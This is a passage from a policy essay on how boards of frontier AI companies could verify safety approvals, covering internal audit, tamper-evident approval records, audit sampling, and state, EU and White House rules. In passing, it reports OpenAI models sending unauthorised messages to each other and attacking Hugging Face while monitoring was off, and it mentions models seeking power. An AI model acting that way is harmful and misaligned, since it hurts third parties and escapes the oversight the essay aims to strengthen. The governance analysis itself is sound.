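He also suggests that whistleblowers could go to internal auditors. For example, an engineer might think a model is showing early signs of seeking power, while the head of research wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for objecting. The engineer could tell the auditors, who don't work for the head of research and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditors are part of the company, the engineer wouldn't have to share confidential material outside it. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring in 2026 might have gone to such auditors.

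Schuett concedes that this is not a typical job for internal auditors. If executives gained influence over the department, directors would also lose both an independent check and a source of complaints. A company that adopts the idea should probably also keep a way for complaints to go directly to a director.

### Friction, capture and skill

OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and that a board inquiry might then have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay could be in a company's interest, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The comparison is not very convincing, because investors who punish an embarrassing demonstration may also punish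 a late launch, and Bard's mistakes were not the kind of danger that a safety review is meant to find.

Executives can also informally influence auditors who are independent on the organisation chart. At Wells Fargo, a division's risk officer edited an audit report about her own division. Schuett would address this by adding outside auditors, independent testers and ethics boards, since executives would presumably find it harder to influence them all at once.

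Few people have experience in both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests that companies hire some auditors and teach them about AI, and some AI specialists and teach them to audit. An auditor can answer some questions without knowing any machine learning, such as whether the DSB approved fine-tuning for GPT-4, but needs to know a good deal about it to judge whether a test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons was thorough.

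Schuett also mentions an old worry that an organisation may gain more from being seen to have auditors than from their work. A new audit department could make a board feel better informed before the department has examined any safety reviews.

### Evidence from other industries

The studies that Schuett cites link internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls, lower perceived risk and better fraud prevention. For one of these studies, Coram, Ferguson and Moroney (2008) combined fraud data from a KPMG survey of 491 organisations in Australia and New Zealand with the respondents' answers to separate questions about internal audit. Organisations with an internal audit department were more likely to detect and report theft of their assets. Those that outsourced internal audit entirely were less likely to detect and report theft than those that kept at least part of it in-house.

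This evidence is modest because the organisations chose whether to have auditors. Those with an audit department may have differed in other ways, and some may have had more theft to find. The finding on perceived risk is harder to interpret, because people may feel safer after an audit whether or not they are safer.

An AI company should expect a similar pattern. If a new audit department works, directors will probably hear about more missed safety reviews at first, and they would be wrong to conclude that staff had become more careless.

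### Four design choices

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact in London, turns Schuett's proposal into four practical decisions.

Auditors can examine the models, the systems around them or how the company makes decisions. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive, can delay a release and go out of date as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of systems test things like monitoring and incident response. Audits of decision-making cost least because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but they can miss technical failures. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had written risk procedures, yet staff left known software flaws unrepaired and attackers exploited them in 2017.

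An audit of decision-making could have found that the GPT-4 approvals were missing. But auditors would have had to examine OpenAI's systems to discover that its monitoring was not running during its July 2026 hacking tests.

A company can staff internal audit with its own employees, an outside firm, or both. Employees know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start sooner and seems more independent, but confidential material has to leave the company, and the firm may also want to sell the company other services. The paper favours an employed chief auditor who brings in specialists as needed. A company can start by outsourcing instead. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

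**Frequency.** Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year. The paper estimates that major AI models are released roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases, most of which customers would already be using. Because answering auditors' questions takes safety staff a lot of time, the paper reserves quarterly audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident. It also suggests shorter reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and software that checks some controls continuously, which could include looking every day for models running without approval.

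The paper describes four types of information that auditors might have access to. Structural information includes organisation charts and board minutes, and procedural information covers written procedures and system designs. Operational information comes from interviews and incident records. Technical information includes system logs, test results and the model itself. Auditors who see only written procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether staff use it. They should tell directors that they can offer only limited assurance.

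Companies have good reason to restrict access to their models, since a thief could misuse one, but they can still give auditors access safely. For example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, temporary access to the hidden reasoning of two models and limited how much it could retrieve. Auditors can also work in a secure room from which they cannot copy anything.

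Board minutes and similar records carry little security risk, and the paper calls them the clearest case for unrestricted access. A company would therefore struggle to justify preventing its auditors from seeing who approved a release.

### Whether any AI company has such a department

When Schuett wrote, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit department. At the end of 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* still found internal audit "almost entirely absent" from the companies' safety policies. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, because its policy was subject to the company's "independent internal audit", though it was unclear whether those auditors examined AI risks or only checked that staff had followed procedure. Anthropic scored 25% and Google DeepMind 10%.

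These scores rate the commitments in the safety policies, and a company can have auditors that its policy doesn't mention. Anthropic's *Head of IT SOX*, an undated job advertisement, describes a post that reports to the company's Head of Internal Audit. "SOX" refers to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting, and the job concerns the computer systems behind Anthropic's accounts. The advertisement does not mention the company's safety policy.

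The person in that post would both design controls and test them. That may be acceptable for accounts, which outside auditors also examine. It would be a poor arrangement for safety reviews, because the auditor would be reporting to directors on how well the auditor's own controls worked.

OpenAI is building an audit team "from the ground up". Its advertisement for a *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, also undated, describes a wide scope that includes model governance, monitoring and human oversight of AI, and mentions reporting to the board. A companion advertisement, *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, covers finance and compliance. Neither mentions the Preparedness Framework or release reviews, although "model governance" could easily include them.

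Both OpenAI posts are listed under the finance department and offer shares on top of a salary of at least $266,000. An auditor who owns shares may gain when a release goes ahead on time, whereas *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* recommends keeping auditors away from incentives tied to releases. OpenAI also wants "trusted partnerships" between its auditors and management, though it asks for people with the confidence to challenge others. At Wells Fargo, an audit director who wanted his team to be seen as a partner lost his independence from the division he audited.

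Anthropic has what it calls an internal audit department and OpenAI is setting one up, but nothing public shows that either company has audited a safety review. Both also signed a White House accord whose signatories promised to form internal teams by December 31, 2026 to monitor model safety. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary. A team that monitors models for management would not be internal audit unless it answered to the board.

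### A record of one approval

An audit trail for a release should let someone who did not attend the meeting work out what the panel decided and why. The table lists what a record of one approval could contain and, for each entry, a past dispute it might have settled.

| Entry | What it should hold | What it might have settled |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the exact model, and the features and users covered | Whether an approval of GPT-4 extended to fine-tuning |
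| Rule applied | The policy clause and its version, or the reason no review was needed | Whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through the DSB |
| Evidence seen | Each test report, its date and its known gaps | How thorough the outside testing of GPT-4 had been |
| Decision | Approved, refused or deferred, separately for each feature | How many of the three disputed GPT-4 features the DSB had approved |
| Dissent | Each objection, who made it and the answer | Why Wells Fargo's executives removed the 1% dismissal figure |
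| Conditions | What staff must do, by when, and who will confirm it | Whether Microsoft could run a limited trial in India |
| Signatures | One from each panel member, made personally | Whether the DSB had decided or an executive had assumed it would agree |
| Time | When the panel decided and when the first user gained access | Whether the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before customers received it |

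The panel's secretary should write the record, because the executive seeking approval has a stake in its contents. Staff should also write a record whenever they decide that a model needs no review. Otherwise an exemption will later look the same as a missed review, because neither is documented.

The fingerprint matters because developers keep changing a model after testing it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* suggests that auditors compare the version that staff tested with the version that customers are using. It also suggests looking for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved objection, and for decisions that the safety policy stopped or changed. If auditors find no such decisions over several years, the models may all have been safe, or the reviews may be a formality.

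A company's lawyers may dislike these proposals because an opponent in a lawsuit could obtain the records. Staff who know this may leave out their doubts. Short, factual entries would reduce the problem, as would letting each person who objects write their own entry. But staff will probably still hold some doubts back, so auditors should still interview people.

Companies also need to keep records long enough. In one of the paper's hypothetical audit findings, a company deleted incident logs on its normal schedule before anyone could investigate. Companies should keep approval records for at least as long as the model is in use, and preferably for some years afterwards.

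### Using chained hashes to protect the record

After an accident, someone with access to the approval records might be tempted to alter them to look better. A technique called hash chaining makes later changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter produces a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

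In a chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before it. If H is the hash function, the fingerprint of entry 41 is

H(text of entry 41, fingerprint of entry 40).

Suppose entry 40 records that the panel refused fine-tuning, and its fingerprint is 7c1e (real ones are much longer). If somebody later changes "refused" to "approved", the fingerprint might become b093. Entry 41 still relies on 7c1e, so anyone who repeats the calculation will see the mismatch. To hide the change, the forger would have to recalculate entry 41 and every entry after it.

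A computer can do that in seconds, so a chain that stays entirely under management's control offers little protection. The company should regularly send the newest fingerprint to someone outside management, such as the chair of the board's safety committee. That one fingerprint is enough to check every earlier entry. If the secretary sends it each Friday, a forger can still rewrite entries made since the last Friday but can't change older ones without being detected.

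Hash chaining can't show that an entry was true when someone made it. If an executive sincerely but wrongly records that the panel approved fine-tuning, the chain will preserve the mistake. It also can't confirm the time typed into an entry, only that the entry existed by the day the secretary sent the fingerprint. And it won't reveal a decision that nobody recorded, so Microsoft's test in India would have left the DSB's chain unbroken.

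Personal signatures help prevent false entries, because several panel members would have to sign something untrue or sign without reading it. Directors should still not treat an unbroken chain of records as evidence that the reviews were good.

### How many records to check

With the three GPT-4 approvals that Altman described, checking one at random would have had a two in three chance of exposing a false claim, and checking two would have been certain to expose one. Auditors will usually face a much lower error rate. If 10% of a large set of records are defective, the chance that 22 random checks all find sound records is 0.9^22, or about 10%, so 22 checks have about a 90% chance of finding at least one defective record. If only 1% are defective, the same chance takes about 230 checks.

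An auditor who finds no defects in a sample of 22 approval records should tell directors that a defect rate of 10% or more is unlikely, and should not say that all the approvals are in order. If 3% of the records were defective, a sample of 22 would still contain no defects about half the time.

Smaller sets need fewer checks. If a company made 30 approvals in a year and three were defective, 16 checks would be enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one. Auditors can easily check every major release, so they don't need to sample those. Sampling is more useful for the many smaller decisions, such as new features, trials with a single customer and exemptions from review.

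These figures assume that auditors recognise every defective record they check. If they notice only 60% of defects, the chance that 22 checks find at least one falls from 90% to about 74%, and they would need 38 checks to bring it back to 90%. Schuett's concern about auditors' skill therefore affects what a board can conclude from the checks.

How auditors choose records matters at least as much as how many they check. They have to pick the records at random, because an executive who picks them can leave out the bad ones. They should also start from a list of the models in use, not from the approvals, so they can catch a model that skipped its review.

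### Who should do the checking

Directors could get independent checks from internal auditors, from an outside firm or from technical advisers of their own.

| | Access | Independence | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Staff, systems and records all year round | Separate from the teams they check, but employees of the company and possibly shareholders | The board dismisses the chief auditor, if the company follows the IIA's framework |
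| Outside auditors | Whatever the contract allows, often less for security reasons | No job at the company, but usually hope for more work from it | Whoever controls the contract, often by not renewing it |
| Directors' technical advisers | Whatever the directors can demand and share | No ties to management if the directors choose and pay them | The directors |

The White House accord requires each company to hire an outside auditor by December 31, though Stan notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Some companies had already promised outside checks in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave G42 90% for committing to annual external audits of its compliance, and gave Anthropic 75%. Anthropic's yearly outside check covers only whether staff followed its procedures, not whether the procedures work. That narrower check is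 still useful to a board that wants to know whether its reports are accurate.

Contracts with independent evaluators need careful wording. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* summarises a Reuters report from October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to control what independent evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information. A company can have a fair reason to cut secrets from a public report, but that reason does not apply to its own directors. A contract could let the company edit the public version while guaranteeing that the board receives the original.

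Outside firms also face the problem that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* This affects judgements about what a model can do much more than checks on whether a review took place.

A technical adviser would be the quickest option to arrange. OpenAI's safety committee could ask for one under the company's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, which entitles the Foundation to the staff it reasonably needs. If each approval record took two hours to check, one adviser could check 22 in just over a week. But one or two advisers could not test a company's monitoring systems, and they would see only what the directors knew to ask for.

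A sensible company would probably start with an adviser and then appoint a chief auditor who can hire outside specialists. The board should set the chief auditor's pay, preferably without shares, and should have to approve any cut to the auditor's budget or access. Otherwise, a formally independent auditor can have little independence in practice. When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, whatever its reasons, METR lost its main technical contact there, which disrupted their arrangement without ending it.

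## What laws and government agreements require directors to be told

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote, and can change, most of the rules on what their directors are told. Since January 2026, California law has also required large AI developers to pass some employees' safety reports to their directors. New York, Illinois, the European Union and the White House also have laws or agreements, and members of Congress have proposed more. Most of these are meant to inform the public or the government, and only some deal with directors directly. The table compares California's law, the EU's code of practice and the White House accord.

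| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors should receive | Employees' safety reports and the company's responses, every quarter | Assurance that the company manages its risks adequately | Reports on whether safety controls work |
| Who it comes from | The company's anonymous reporting channel | Internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help where appropriate | The teams running the controls, and internal and outside auditors |
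| Who checks it | No outside audit required | The European Commission supervises the company | The outside auditor |
| Penalty for a false statement | Up to $1 million, paid by the company | Fines for misleading the Commission | None |

### California's anonymous channel

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies its strictest rules to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

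Such a company must give employees who handle the risk of serious safety incidents a way to report concerns anonymously. These employees can report if they believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53's safety rules, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

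The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. On a plain reading, directors should get the reports themselves, whereas under Anthropic's policy the board gets only updates about them. Anthropic introduced those quarterly updates a month after SB 53 took effect, so the law may have prompted them. At OpenAI, the reports should also reach Kolter, because the company's memorandum with California gives him whatever its directors regularly receive.

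If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the sharing rule "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director", but the other officers and directors still receive the report. In 2022, a rule like this would have let an OpenAI employee tell the directors about the missing GPT-4 approvals without the company having to show Altman the report.

However, the exception applies only when a report accuses someone. If an employee reports that a model skipped its review without knowing who was responsible, the chief executive will receive the report along with everyone else. SB 53 also doesn't specify who runs the channel. If that person works for an accused executive, the executive may hear about the report anyway. A company could avoid both problems by having a director or an outside firm receive the reports first.

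Quarterly sharing is also slow. OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorised messages between models in May 2026, and the models attacked Hugging Face in July. A report made in May could have met the legal deadline and still reached directors after the attack.

The sharing rule covers only reports made through the channel. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring emailed executives instead, and SB 53 does not require executives to forward such emails to directors. The law may protect the senders, because it bars companies from retaliating against safety staff who report a qualifying danger to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

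Outside evaluators are not on that list. This could matter to someone like Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. According to Koch, Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI's stated reason was that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information.

### California's rule on false statements

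SB 53 bars a developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its most powerful models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about its "implementation of, or compliance with" its published safety framework. The law excuses a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Because the statement must meet both conditions, a company might not be excused if its chief executive announced in good faith that a review had taken place but hadn't checked.

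It is unclear whether this rule covers a false report to directors. The attorney general could argue that lawmakers wrote "publish" elsewhere in the law when they meant public documents, but did not limit this rule to public statements. The company could reply that the rule applies to statements by the developer, and that a chief executive briefing the board is one part of the developer informing another. Lawmakers could settle this by adding a few words about reports to directors.

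Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which the company pays, not the executive, and which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue, probably much less than a delayed release would cost. The penalty also doesn't apply to a company that fails to pass employees' reports to its directors, because that duty is in a separate part of the law, which covers employment. An employee could sue over it, but might never find out that the directors hadn't seen the report.

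California's SB 53 may help directors by requiring a large developer to follow its own safety framework. If the framework promises a review before every release, skipping one is now illegal. Courts apply directors' duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty, more firmly to legal compliance than to business risk, so directors have a stronger reason to ask whether each review took place.

Companies write these frameworks themselves, though. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including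 loss of control. It has published no tiers for the major models it has released since, including GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

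This dispute shows how a true statement could mislead directors. If an executive told directors that staff had assessed Astra under "our safety framework", meaning the Preparedness Framework, the directors might assume that staff had also assigned the tiers promised under SB 53. A director should ask which framework the executive means and whether staff have completed every assessment in it.

SB 53 also requires large developers to produce documents that directors can compare with what executives tell them. Developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally. A director can ask for copies. Executives have a legal reason to be careful in these documents, which they may not have when they brief the board.

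### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days in most cases. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced that the attorney general could sue companies for making false statements or failing to file reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

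Faster reporting to a state may not help directors. SB 53, for example, does not require a company to tell its board about an incident it reports to California. Directors should ask to receive every such report at the same time as the state, which would take the company almost no extra work.

New York's Department of Financial Services has a better model for keeping boards informed. It requires the head of information security at a bank or insurer to report to the board in writing at least once a year. An equivalent rule for AI companies could require the head of safety to send the board a signed list of every release and its review.

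Illinois has gone further on outside checks. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require this. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them.

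An annual audit could be the most direct legal check on whether a claimed review took place, if auditors start from a list of releases. Directors would benefit most if the auditor sent the full findings to them and to management at the same time.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote in 2025, deals more directly with how a board gets its information. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined.

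The code's safety and security chapter separates the people who manage a risk from those who check how well they manage it. A company can meet the chapter's governance requirements by making a committee of supervising directors, such as a risk or audit committee, responsible for overseeing how the company manages the most serious risks. A senior executive monitors those risks and supports the teams that deal with them, but may not also run research or product development. A head of internal audit or someone similar tells the supervising directors whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

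This scheme closely resembles the Three Lines Model and is clearer than anything in the American laws described here. The ban on combining risk monitoring with product development would prevent the person who wants a model released from also being the main source of reassurance about it. The code also lists anonymous staff surveys as a way to learn whether people feel able to raise concerns. Such surveys could have been useful to OpenAI's directors in 2023.

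But much of the code applies only "as appropriate", and a company can meet the requirements in other ways. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its obligations or giving the Commission misleading information. Those fines could be far larger than California's, but misleading only the directors would not count as misleading the Commission.

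### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safeguards.

Companies should have controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of directors should receive reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and outside reviewers, and make sure the company deals with the findings.

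Of the American measures, this may be the best designed for directors, because the auditors report to them. If an executive said that monitoring was running on every test, the committee could check that claim against the auditor's report. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI's directors had no such report before the attack on Hugging Face.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan lists what they agreed to:

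- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls.

The commitment on directors is weaker, because a company could miss the deadline without violating it. Each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by January 31 to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also have to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to test. Hiring them early could help if the auditors comment on the standards before the companies adopt them, but the agreement does not require the auditors to comment.

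The accord is voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". The accord states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Supporters can fairly point out that the companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas Illinois's audits start well over a year after its law passed. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. Koch objects that under a voluntary system a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". That objection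 applies to directors as much as to the public, unless the board committee can choose the auditor and see the full results.

### Bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

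The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

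A government evaluator working inside the company could learn that a panel had not approved a model even if no executive mentioned it. But directors would benefit only if the law required the evaluator to tell them as well as the government. Government staff can also be misled. The OCC found that the risk officer of Wells Fargo's Community Bank had given false information to OCC examiners.

The bills also face political resistance. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive".

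### One false statement under each rule

Suppose in March 2028 a chief executive tells the directors of a large AI company that its safety panel has approved a new model, including a version that customers can fine-tune. The panel approved only the basic model. In its published framework, the company promises to get approval for both, but it releases both the next day.

The release violates SB 53 regardless of what the directors were told, because the company has not followed its own framework, and California could fine it up to $1 million. California might also fine the company for its statement to the board, depending on how a court read the rule. The case for that fine would be much clearer if the company repeated the claim in the report it published with the model. New York could also sue over a false statement in the documents that the RAISE Act requires.

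These penalties matter only if someone discovers the missing approval. A panel member could report it through California's anonymous channel, and the directors should then receive the report within a quarter. If the report accused the chief executive of lying, the company would not have to share it with the chief executive. If nobody reported the problem, an Illinois auditor might find it in the next annual audit, perhaps many months after customers started using the model.

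Under the EU code, an internal auditor who routinely compared releases with approvals could discover the inaccuracy sooner. The White House accord would give the board committee information from both the internal team and the outside auditor, but the chief executive would face no penalty for misleading the committee. If the MONITOR Act had passed, a government official would have had to approve the model before its release and could have asked for the panel's decision.

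None of the measures already adopted would have required anyone to show the directors the panel's signed decision at the March meeting. They would still have had to ask for it, as Toner did. The company would pay any penalties under California's law and the EU's AI Act, so its shareholders would bear the cost of the chief executive's statement. The chief executive could be personally liable under Delaware's duty for officers, but only with proof of bad faith.

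### Cost, box-ticking and paid auditors

Companies can reasonably object to the cost of audits, which take up the time of both auditors and safety staff. California and New York spare small companies by imposing the heaviest duties only above a revenue threshold of $500 million. Large companies could start by checking each year whether every required review took place, which is much cheaper than testing whether the reviews prevent harm. Passing existing reports to directors costs very little.

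Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder than paying for them. In 2025, California's lawmakers thought the industry might need until 2030 to find enough, but six companies now have to find auditors by the end of 2026. A rushed auditor may check little more than documents, though checking documents would be enough to find a missing approval.

Legal duties can also encourage superficial compliance, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less, or to write its promises too vaguely for anyone to show it broke them. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days. Directors could ask to see each change in advance, with an explanation of what staff will no longer have to do.

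The most serious objection is that the companies will choose and pay their own auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, Desai (2026) describes a "giant loophole" in the White House accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the question is fair.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' reports can depend on the way they are paid. Factories there normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then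 cut their pollution. The safety of an AI model is harder to measure than pollution, but it is easier to check whether a panel approved a release.

American law deals with the same conflict in financial auditing. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made directors on the audit committee, not executives, responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's outside auditor. It also created a body to inspect the audit firms. Without waiting for a similar law, the board committees at the six AI companies could hire the outside auditors themselves before the December 31 deadline and receive the findings directly.
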